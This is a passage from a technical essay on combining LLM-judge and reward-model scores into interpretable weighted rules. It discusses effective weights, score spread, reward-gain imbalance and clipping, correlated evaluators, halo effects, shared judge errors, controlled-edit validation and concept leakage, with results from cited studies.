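Even the most flexible function of the scores can't fully account for priorities that depend on the prompt. Suppose raters care only about harmlessness on half of all prompts and only about accuracy on the other half. If the two scores are uncorrelated and equally spread, the best rule that doesn't use the prompt is their plain average, with an R² of 0.5. A rule that uses the prompt to switch between the scores reaches an R² of 1. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the average reaches 0.9.

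Sprejer and colleagues' two learned rules performed almost equally well, but neither received the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether fixed priorities are good enough. Weights can instead vary with the prompt, as in ArmoRM, but such weights performed worse than fixed ones in experiments by Li, Chen and colleagues, so a developer can't assume that varying them will help.

The largest loss probably comes from information that the evaluators never pass to the rule. Qian and colleagues edited correct answers so that each violated exactly one criterion, then had language models judge the criteria one at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the violation, with no false alarms, in 27% of cases, and Llama-3.1-405B in 34%. These figures rose to 31% and 37% when the models were also given the broader headings above each criterion. The test is strict, since a judge that gets 88% of single verdicts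 right would pass it only about 28% of the time on a rubric with ten criteria. Even so, most lists of verdicts contained at least one mistake before any rule combined them.

A developer can recover some of the lost information by adding a holistic score to the sum as one more evaluator. Go and colleagues in effect did this by including "helpfulness", which is close to an overall judgement. Their rule is still a sum of fourteen terms that anyone can check, but the more weight the holistic score gets, the more the decision depends on a model that nobody can interpret.

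## Does a larger weight mean that an evaluator matters more?

Suppose a developer gives a harmlessness evaluator half the weight in a weighted sum, but every answer scores between 0.90 and 0.94 on it. Harmlessness can then change the result by at most 0.02. An accuracy evaluator with a weight of 0.2 and scores from 0.1 to 0.9 can change it by 0.16, eight times as much. Anyone who uses the weights to rank the two evaluators by influence gets the order wrong, even though the rule is fully visible.

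An evaluator's effective weight is its actual influence on the result. It depends on the written weight, how widely the evaluator's scores vary, and how they correlate with the other evaluators' scores. Another problem with fitted weights is that quite different sets may predict the labels about equally well.

### Spread

A weight means nothing without the scale of the scores it multiplies. If a developer multiplies every accuracy score by 10 and divides the accuracy weight by 10, every answer keeps its result. When the evaluators' scores are uncorrelated, evaluator $k$ accounts for this share of the variance of the weighted sum:

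$$\frac{w_k^2 \sigma_k^2}{\sum_j w_j^2 \sigma_j^2},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of its scores.

People who build indices for ranking countries and universities have the same problem. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the scores are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, publications account for 7/9 (78%) of the variance of the total score and each of the others for 11%. (The paper prints 1.6% for the others, which must be a slip, since the shares should add up to 1.) In a real university ranking from 2008, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence.

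Spread also affects how to interpret the fitted rule of Sprejer and colleagues, in which harmlessness ranked near the bottom. If few of their 2,000 answers were harmful, the harmlessness scores varied too little to predict much. The harmlessness judge could look unimportant on that data and still matter most when an answer is harmful.

The usual remedy is to standardise each evaluator's scores, so that all have the same spread. *MO-GRPO* (2025) does this for GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of answers to one prompt and rewards each according to how far it scores above the group's average. If a developer adds two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 3 and 1, the training signal has a correlation of 0.95 with the first and 0.32 with the second. Standardising the rewards first makes both correlations 0.71.

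### Reward gain

Equal spread doesn't guarantee equal information, since an evaluator that returns random numbers can have a wide spread too. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, separate the two. They study rubrics in which a judge model answers "yes" or "no" to each criterion. The score $D_k$ is the logarithm of the judge's probability of "yes" divided by its probability of "no", so a confident "yes" gives a large positive number. Let $Y_k$ be 1 if the answer truly meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reward gain of the criterion is the difference between the average scores in the two cases:

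$$\Delta_k = E[D_k \mid Y_k = 1] - E[D_k \mid Y_k = 0].$$

Meeting a criterion with weight $w_k$ therefore raises the expected result by $w_k \Delta_k$. With Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, as the judge, the gains $\Delta_k$ averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so equal weights gave the criteria quite unequal influence.

Fan and colleagues then split the difference between two answers' rewards exactly into three parts. Suppose answer U meets $n_U$ of the $K$ criteria, answer V meets $n_V$, and all weights are equal. With $\bar\Delta$ for the average gain and $\varepsilon$ for the deviation of a score from the judge's average for met or unmet criteria,

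$$R_U - R_V = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(n_U - n_V)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{Uk} - Y_{Vk})}_{\text{imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{Uk} - \varepsilon_{Vk})}_{\text{residual}}.$$

The base signal favours the answer that meets more criteria. The imbalance favours the answer that meets the criteria with large gains, and the residual is the judge's remaining error. In this made-up example, U meets two criteria and V meets one:

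| Criterion | Score of U | Score of V | Met by | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 10 | V | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | −3 | U | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | −3 | U | 5 |

The judge gets every verdict right, yet V wins with an average score of 1.33 against U's 0.33. The base signal gives U a lead of 2.78, but the imbalance subtracts 3.78 because V meets the one criterion on which the judge is extremely confident. With only two answers, the residual is zero.

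Giving every criterion the same gain would make U win in the example, but it made the rankings worse on real data. Fan and colleagues used the true labels to shift and rescale each criterion's scores, so that unmet criteria averaged 0 and met ones averaged 1. They then counted the prompts for which the rule ranked all candidate answers in the correct order, based on how many criteria each answer truly met. For Mistral-7B on PointRubric, a dataset with a true label for every criterion, the count fell from 314 of 417 prompts (75.30%) to 293 (70.26%).

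This happens because rescaling also changes the errors. Suppose the judge's scores have typical errors of 1 on two criteria, with gains of 20 and 2. Dividing by the gains changes the errors to 0.05 and 0.5, so the criterion that the judge could barely assess now adds ten times as much noise as the other. Before rescaling, the criteria on which the judge clearly separated good answers from bad ones had more influence, and the judge often deserves more trust on those criteria.

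Part of the loss may come from how the experiment estimated the gains. Fan and colleagues calculated them separately for each prompt, from a handful of answers, so some gains were probably small by chance, and dividing by them would have magnified the errors. The result is a reason to avoid rescaling from little data, but it doesn't show that a developer who estimates gains from thousands of answers would also lose accuracy.

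Imbalance can also help. For Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the original scores ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer, but only 86.44% when it favoured the worse one. These figures cover the 303 prompts on which every criterion had both met and unmet cases, because a gain cannot be calculated otherwise. With Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger judge, the figures were 98.08% and 94.25%. Some difference is inevitable because the imbalance either adds to the correct margin or subtracts from it. The gap measures how often the subtraction is large enough to put a pair in the wrong order.

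### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues' remedy limits extreme scores but otherwise leaves the gains alone. It pools all the scores for one prompt and splits them into a low cluster and a high cluster so that scores lie as close as possible to the median of their own cluster. It then raises any score below the lower median to that median and lowers any score above the upper median to that median. Scores in between don't change, and the rule averages all the resulting scores.

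In the example, the low cluster is −4, −3 and −3, and the high cluster is 2, 3 and 10, so the limits are −3 and 3. V's score of 10 becomes 3, and U's score of −4 becomes −3. U now wins, 0.67 to −1. The procedure needs no labels, and a person can repeat it by hand for a short rubric.

The table gives the share of prompts with a fully correct ranking. RubricHub-6 has 565 prompts, each with 16 criteria and six answers, so fully correct rankings are much rarer there.

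| Judge and dataset | Original scores | Equal gains | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30% | 70.26% | 77.22% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 12.39% | 16.11% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89% | 79.14% | 85.37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 21.95% | 42.12% |

Clipping improved the ranking in all four cases, but three of the gains were small, at eight, seven and two prompts. The last gain was substantial, at 29 prompts, but the labels in that case came from a model's review instead of from people. Across both judges and datasets, where the imbalance favoured the worse answer, clipping corrected 58 pairs and made 24 wrong that had been right. Most of the benefit came from the upper limit. The rule ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly with that limit alone and 1,007 with both limits.

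The gain in training was larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with each kind of reward and tested it on WritingBench, where another model scores the texts from 10 to 100. The WritingBench score rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with the original rewards and 52.2 with the clipped ones, averaged over three runs.

They also tested whether stated importance works as a weight. PointRubric marks some criteria as hard requirements and counts them three times as much as the others. In this test the true ranking used those same importances, so entering them as weights should have helped. Compared with equal weights, these weights raised the share of perfect rankings in four of ten settings, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in two. Most of the changes were under one point. Weights that a small network learned from labels did better than equal weights in nine of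 the ten settings.

### Overlap between evaluators

Standardising the scores would not solve the dean's problem if teaching and administrative work were correlated. If their correlation were 0.7 and neither were correlated with publications, equal weights would give publications a squared correlation of 0.23 with the total, and teaching and administration 0.66 each. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

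The overlap that helps Dawes's simple sums do well can also leave the weights with hardly any effect. The 2009 Human Development Index gave school enrolment a weight of 11% and income per person a weight of 33%. Yet Paruolo and colleagues estimated that the index would vary 81% less, on average, among countries with the same enrolment, and 84% less among countries with the same income per person. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic" because all four indicators rise and fall together. Automated evaluators that read the same answer often overlap too.

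Fitting can respond to overlap by reversing the sign of a weight. Take two evaluators with standardised scores whose correlations with the human label are $r_1 = 0.6$ and $r_2 = 0.4$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. Regression gives the weights

$$w_1 = \frac{r_1 - \rho\, r_2}{1 - \rho^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{r_2 - \rho\, r_1}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

In the following table, each evaluator agrees with people exactly as much in every row. Only the correlation between the evaluators changes.

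| $\rho$ | Weight of the first | Weight of the second | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.373 |
| 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.360 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | −0.22 | 0.378 |
| 0.9 | 1.26 | −0.74 | 0.463 |

At $\rho = 0.8$ the second evaluator has a negative weight, although people tend to prefer the answers that it scores highly. The weight is negative because, among answers with the same score from the first evaluator, those with a higher score from the second tend to have slightly lower labels.

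The second evaluator may be correcting a fault in the first. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example with two inputs, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is a distraction. The best prediction of $s$ is $x_1 - x_2$, so the weights are 1 and −1. If $s$ is quality and $d$ is length, the first evaluator rewards both and the second measures only length. The rule subtracts length to undo the first evaluator's bias, even if people don't care about length at all.

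Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a model may need age to adjust the reading, so age gets a weight even though it isn't informative by itself. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) finds that even the best possible classifier in a simple linear setting gives the suppressor a non-zero weight, so better fitting doesn't remove the effect.

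An answer that scores one standard deviation higher on the second evaluator scores, on average, 0.8 standard deviations higher on the first. Its predicted label is therefore higher by $0.78 \times 0.8 - 0.22 = 0.40$, which matches the second evaluator's correlation with people. So the weight of −0.22 is not evidence that people dislike what the second evaluator measures.

The sign of the second weight still matters when somebody uses the rule to choose or train. Because the weight is negative, a change that lowers the second score and leaves the first alone raises the combined score. If the second evaluator measures harmlessness, the rule rewards a loss of harmlessness, even though it predicts past labels as well as any weighted sum can.

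In this case a developer can avoid the problem by dropping the second evaluator, which lowers R² only from 0.378 to 0.36 and leaves a rule with one positive weight. With 100 labelled answers, the second weight has a standard error of about 0.13 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.48 to 0.04, so the data may not even establish its sign.

Overlap also makes it hard to say what an evaluator's effective weight is. The psychometricians Stanley and Wang proposed a formula in 1968:

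$$e_k = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_k s_k,\, y)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)},$$

where $y$ is the combined score. These values add up to 1, but in the example they are 1.24 and −0.24. Paruolo and colleagues object that a negative number can't be a share of variance. They prefer the share by which the variance of $y$ would fall, on average, if one score were fixed. For straight-line relationships that is the squared correlation with $y$, which is 0.95 for the first evaluator and 0.42 for the second.

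The formula from 1968 thus gives the second evaluator a negative influence, while the squared correlation gives it a considerable positive one. Both results are correct. The formula counts only the evaluator's own term in the sum, whereas the squared correlation also includes whatever the first evaluator contributes in the same direction. The squared correlation is more useful for predicting which answers will win, but an overseer who wants to know what editing the weight would do needs the evaluator's own term.

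A developer might try to work backwards from the intended influence to the weights that produce it. Paruolo and colleagues tried this for five indices. In four of them, no set of positive weights gave the indicators the influence that their published weights implied. In the fifth, an index of sustainability, two components that should count equally needed weights of 0.16 and 0.41. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) later offered three tools for investigating such effects. Even where suitable weights exist, the developer must choose between using them, which will look wrong to a reader, and using weights that state the intended importance but don't produce it.

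### Many weights fit almost equally well

A fitted rule is the best one on a particular set of labels, but many other rules often perform almost as well, especially when the labels are noisy. These rules form its Rashomon set, which *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines as the models whose expected error is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model.

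For a weighted sum of two standardised scores, one can calculate the set directly. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the distances of the weights from their best values, R² falls by

$$\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + 2\rho\,\delta_1\delta_2.$$

Suppose an overseer regards a loss of $\epsilon = 0.02$ as negligible. In the example with $\rho = 0.8$, the first weight can then be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.01 and the second from −0.46 to 0.01. Each range extends $\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\rho^2)}$ to either side of the best value. That distance is 0.14 for uncorrelated evaluators, 0.24 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.45 at 0.95.

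The two weights can't vary independently within these ranges. If the second weight is near zero, the first has to be near 0.6. A list of separate ranges would hide such trade-offs, so *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) represents each good model as a point, with one coordinate for its reliance on each input, and studies the whole cloud.

Fitted weights are therefore weak evidence of what people value. Suppose an accuracy judge and a completeness judge each have a correlation of 0.5 with people's ratings and of 0.9 with each other. The best rule gives both a weight of 0.26 and reaches an R² of 0.263, while a rule that uses either judge alone reaches 0.25. The ratings are thus little help in distinguishing raters who care about both qualities from raters who care about just one. Similar scores from two fitted rules, like those of Go and colleagues, don't resolve this, because different weights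 on overlapping features can produce nearly the same scores.

The curves of an additive model have the same weakness. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted such models to ten datasets with nine algorithms. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The average AUCs of the four leading algorithms were less than 0.2 percentage points apart, but their curves often differed.

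Three models predicted which of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Race had practically no effect in the model trained by always improving the most informative feature next, but a strong effect in the model made of smooth splines. Their AUCs were 74.5% and 74.3%, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Predicted risk rose steeply with length of stay in the spline model but stayed flat in the third model, which had an AUC of 74.2%.

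Chang and colleagues warn that when an algorithm relies on a few features, those features can hide the effects of others correlated with them. For example, a model that doesn't use race may still reproduce a racial pattern through postcodes. Similarly, harmlessness may still affect the fitted rule when the harmlessness judge has zero weight, because a correlated politeness judge may account for some of its effect.

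They also generated labels from known curves to test whether accurate models recovered those curves. Splines were the most misleading of the six methods, in that their rank for accuracy exceeded their rank for recovering the true curves by the most. They did worst when the true curves had sudden jumps. In one hospital dataset, somebody had replaced missing values of a lung-function measurement with the average, 332. Those patients were healthier than most, so the risk dropped sharply at exactly 332. Tree-based models found the drop, but the spline smoothed it away. If a judge in Sprejer and colleagues' spline model returned a default score whenever it was unsure, that judge's curve might well not show it.

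Ranges can still support a claim that one fitted model can't. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, whose scores US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They fitted flexible models to the scores of 3,373 Broward County defendants and measured how much each model's error grew when they scrambled some of its inputs. In their reference model, scrambling race and sex multiplied the error by 1.09, while scrambling age, prior offences and the type of charge multiplied it by 2.78.

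Among all models with an error at most about 10% higher, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, record and charge ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Some nearly equivalent models therefore relied on race and sex far more than the reference model did. But the two ranges don't overlap, so every good model in the class relied more on age, record and charge than on race and sex. Sampling error weakens this claim a little, since the 95% intervals, 1.00 to 1.73 and 1.62 to 3.96, do overlap. The ranges can also be fragile. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing measures of importance are unstable even when computed over the whole Rashomon set.

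## Do the evaluators measure what their names say?

The most serious objection to interpretable rules is that an evaluator's name is only a label a developer chose, and the evaluator may not measure the quality it is named after. A developer may know exactly how much a harmlessness score affects a combination rule's result without knowing whether harmful answers get low scores. If harmful answers don't get low scores, the entry "harmlessness, weight 0.3" misleads everyone who reads it.

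LLM judges can match human ratings closely on average and still be sensitive to how they are set up. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a mean deviation of 0.11 points from human ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, and its toxicity judges outperformed standard classifiers. But changing the rating scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. On a task of classifying answers as accurate or not, switching to another judge model changed leniency by as much as 56.1 percentage points. A small average deviation also doesn't show which property of an answer raised or lowered its score.

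### Schematic adherence

When one judge gives both criterion scores and an overall verdict, a developer can check whether the verdict fits the scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calls the degree of fit schematic adherence. The study covered four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. In a single response, each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count for the topic, and then gave an overall verdict.

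The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 1 to 5 and fitted the overall verdict $o$ to the five criterion scores $f_1, \dots, f_5$:

$$o = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_j + \varepsilon.$$

A second fit added the squares of the scores and their pairwise products. Schematic adherence is the higher R² of the two fits, so it measures how much of the variation in a judge's verdicts the judge's own criterion scores can explain.

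| Judge | R², weighted sum | R², with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

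All four judges are now old. The extra terms raised R² by less than 0.04, so the judges weren't simply following a rule with mild curves and interactions. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) treats the unexplained part as a bias from outside the rubric and measures its size by $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$, which is 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 for the worst result in the table.

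But the low figures could have other causes. Random variation in a verdict lowers R² just as a hidden standard does. When the software could not extract a rating, the researchers recorded "no preference", which adds noise. The instructions also let the judge reweight the criteria for each topic, whereas the regression uses one set of weights throughout. The reweighting may not matter much, because most of the criteria had rank correlations above 0.93 with one another. If a verdict followed one criterion on half the questions and another on the rest, and the two had equal spread and a correlation of 0.93, their plain average would still explain 96.5% of the variation in the verdict.

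Low schematic adherence is an argument against holistic scoring. If the criterion scores explain only 30% of the variation in a judge's verdicts, a reader of the rubric can't reconstruct how the judge decided. With an explicit rule, the scores determine the result completely, but they are the same scores that failed to explain the verdicts. The regression can't show whether the scores or the verdicts were more accurate. The rule is an improvement if the scores were sound and the verdicts careless, but if the verdicts reflected real qualities of the answers that the scores missed, the rule discards the better judgment.

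High adherence also doesn't show that the criterion scores measure what their names say. A judge that forms one general impression and records it as all five criterion scores and the overall score has an R² of 1, but its criterion scores contain no separate information about the criteria.

Aggregation can also make adherence look better than it is for individual answers. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into the benchmark's ratings of whole models, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. They argue that the conversion hides the judges' inconsistency. Errors that cancel over many questions could produce the same figure. But for training, a developer needs criterion scores that are right for each answer.

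### The halo effect

In psychology, a halo effect occurs when a general impression affects every separate rating. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 in people's ratings of other people. High correlations among ratings don't prove a halo effect, since a student who argues well often has good grammar too. A test for it has to remove the part of the correlation that comes from real quality.

Sunkavalli (2026) attempted this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit whose hypotheses and analyses were registered before data collection. Twelve language-model judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times each on five competencies. A statistical model predicted every score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. Sunkavalli then looked at the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted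 on both grammar and argument, a general impression may have raised both scores. The correlation between residuals for different competencies averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

The planned comparison with people suggested that the judges were worse, but the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria. The people were trained raters of two sets of English essays, and they had an average of 0.148. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven of the judges score the English essays on the human raters' criteria, and fitted one model to all the scores for each set. This check was not in the registered plan.

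| Essays | Halo in judges, range | Halo in judges, median | Halo in the two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved, because the measure depends heavily on which other raters are in the model. The same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only people. One possible reason is that the combined model estimates an essay's quality from eleven judges and two people, so the estimate mostly reflects the judges' opinion. A person who simply likes an essay more than the judges do would then score it above the prediction on every criterion, which looks like halo.

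Even if judges are no worse than people, the halo effect makes a rule harder to control. Suppose an overseer sets the weight on style to zero because polished writing has been winning too often. If polish also raises the scores for correctness and completeness, it will still affect the result through those two weights.

The audit also found large differences in severity. On the 1,000-point scale of the Portuguese essays, the twelve judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points, although their correlations with the human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56. Differences in severity matter most when a score is used as a gate. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge failed 56% of all essays even though the human scores would have passed them. Correcting the judge's average using 100 essays with human scores reduced that share to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%.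 A threshold such as "harmlessness at least 0.5" is therefore meaningful only for a specific, calibrated judge.

### Errors that evaluators share

If evaluators made unrelated mistakes, a developer could measure each property with several of them and average the scores. Suppose each of $K$ evaluators has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The error variance of the average is then

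$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, ten evaluators reduce the variance only to $0.55\,\sigma^2$, whereas two independent ones would reduce it to $0.5\,\sigma^2$.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for errors shared by two quite different kinds of evaluator. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of permitted answers and write no text. The researchers compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with low-cost language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Every evaluator judged the same 5,003 pairs of text and criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels.

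For each of seven sets of graded ratings, the researchers took the 12 errors Jev was most confident about. The three language-model judges gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced a rate of 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and correct label. The judges repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with a predicted 47.9%. More expensive judges from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors.

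The judges also agreed more with one another than with people. On essays by language learners, their average agreement was 0.38 with each other and 0.18 with the human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 0.66 and 0.31. A developer who takes agreement among judges as a sign of accuracy would be too confident in both cases. A panel's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the verdict of its best member.

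Some of these errors may be faults in the labels. In the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The labels may also measure something other than their names suggest. In HelpSteer2, human ratings of correctness correlated at 0.94 with ratings of overall helpfulness, so a judge that assessed only correctness, and did so accurately, could still be counted wrong. People may also have followed rating conventions that nobody wrote down for the judges. For the learners' essays, each label was the average of the human ratings, rounded to the nearest level with halves rounded up. Of these labels, 36.3% were at one of the top two levels, while Jev and the three language-model judges each chose those levels at most 4.2% of the time.

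Judges from different model families give more varied opinions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that disagreement among five open-weight judges was 2.17 times as large across families as within them, after removing differences in how judges used the scale. A panel from one family therefore contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. However, mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed for a given reliability. Greater disagreement also doesn't mean that errors are independent, and the shared errors that Rao and Callison-Burch found spanned three companies and two kinds of model. Methods such as CARE try to estimate shared errors from the scores, but they have to assume which common pattern in the scores reflects quality.

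### Changing only the named property

Developers usually validate an evaluator by checking how often it agrees with labels, but an evaluator can agree often for the wrong reason. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* by building simple predictors that saw only surface features of two answers, such as length, punctuation and formatting. On four public benchmarks, these predictors picked the answer with the better label in 55% to 67% of pairs. On RewardBench, a judge that always picked the shorter answer would be right 59.7% of the time.

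Statistics of reliability have a different weakness. They typically compare the variance of true quality among the scored texts with the variance of the errors:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}.$$

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that a judge's reliability depends partly on how much the texts it scores vary in quality. A judge with an error variance of 1 has a reliability of 0.9 on texts whose quality has a variance of 9, but only 0.5 when that variance is 1. Assessing the judge itself requires correct labels or several phrasings of its instructions.

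Controlled edits test more directly whether a score measures the property it is named for. A researcher changes only that property in a text and checks that the score changes, then changes something irrelevant and checks that the score stays the same. Both tests are necessary, because an evaluator that always returns 0.9 for harmlessness would pass the second.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to one property, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, such as from the group studied to people in general. Others made the claim stronger, such as by changing "may reduce" to "reduces". Neutral edits changed the format, the tone or the order of clauses. One model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three people who didn't know which version was the original then judged whether one sentence claimed more than the other.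 The test kept only the edits whose effect a majority confirmed.

Seven judges, none of them a flagship model, graded each sentence. The researchers converted the grades into verdicts using a separate cutoff for each judge, chosen so that at least 90% of neutral edits left its verdict unchanged. On average, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of neutral edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of those edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, after 9.3%. Verdicts changed more often when an edit widened a claim's scope (38.3%) than when it made the claim stronger (26.2%). They changed least often when an edit removed a hedge (21.0%).

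The scores carry some information, since a real change altered the verdict almost six times as often as a neutral one. The 31.9% figure may understate how useful the grades would be in a weighted sum, which would register a fall in a grade even if it didn't cross the cutoff. Still, a rule containing an "overclaiming" score from one of these judges would often treat a hedged claim and an unhedged one alike. The result covers only one property, and harmlessness could be easier or harder to detect.

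Good edits are also difficult to make. The first batch of supposedly neutral padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Annotators thought the claim had changed in 67.4% of 46 cases. Even after a filter removed such phrases, people disagreed about whether extra detail was neutral, so the researchers excluded both kinds of lengthening from the test.

A developer could extend the method to a whole combination rule. Let $M_{kj}$ be the average change in evaluator $k$'s score after an edit to property $j$. Under a weighted sum, the edit changes the combined score by

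$$\sum_k w_k M_{kj}.$$

Take the weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.2 for harmlessness and 0.3 for clarity from the earlier examples, and suppose that inserting a dangerous instruction into an answer has these effects:

| Evaluator | Weight | Change in score | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.050 |
| Harmlessness | 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.030 |
| Clarity | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.015 |

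The rule penalizes the harm by 0.095, but less than a third of that comes from the harmlessness score. If an overseer removed the harmlessness evaluator and kept the other weights the same, the penalty would still be 0.065. This problem differs from the effect of overlap on fitted weights because it arises even if a person chose every weight by hand.

### Concept leakage

Researchers who build image classifiers have met the same problem in concept bottleneck models. These models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, first predict named concepts and then calculate the final label from those concepts alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and the label might be the severity of arthritis. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct the concept and get a new prediction. A combination rule is meant to give its overseer the same kind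 of control.

In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that the concept scores in such models can carry information beyond the named concepts, a problem known as concept leakage. The final step can use this extra information, which makes an explanation in terms of the concepts misleading.

A set of evaluators can leak in a similar way. For example, a harmlessness judge might give 0.95 to safe answers with a confident tone and 0.90 to equally safe answers with a hesitant one. A reader would take both scores to mean "harmless". If people prefer confident answers, a fitted rule will put more weight on harmlessness, and part of that weight will reward confidence. This may make the rule's predictions more accurate while making "harmlessness" a less accurate name for what the weight rewards. ArmoRM's reliance on "code complexity" for a list of synonyms may be an example.

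In this example, rounding the scores to "safe" or "unsafe" would remove the leak, but it would also discard real differences between slightly and extremely harmful answers. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the natural remedies for leakage did not fully work in their models. If there are enough yes/no scores, their pattern can still identify something that none of the individual questions covers. A developer can check for leakage by taking answers that people consider equally harmless and testing whether the harmlessness score still predicts which ones they prefer.

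### Better questions and simpler checks

The cheapest way to reduce the halo effect is to ask about each criterion in a separate request, so that the judge cannot see the scores it has already given. In Sunkavalli's test with six low-cost judges, this reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments, separate requests cost about 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as sending the whole rubric at once.

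Scoring each criterion in a separate request does not make a judge's errors independent. The judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors when they judged one criterion at a time and 96.8% when they read the whole rubric. The judge still sees the whole answer each time, so whatever misled it once can mislead it again. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but did not change the ranking of models.

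Narrower questions leave less room for a general impression. "Does the answer contain a short apology?" is easier to answer than "Is the tone appropriate?", and an editor can test the evaluator by adding or removing an apology. Mu and colleagues used 21 yes/no propositions of this kind for safety rewards. Rao and Callison-Burch mention earlier work, *CheckEval*, in which yes/no checklists raised agreement, but their own results on two yes/no benchmarks show that such questions can still be hard. Their three language-model judges were right on 76% to 79% of chemistry criteria and 70% to 80% of medical ones.

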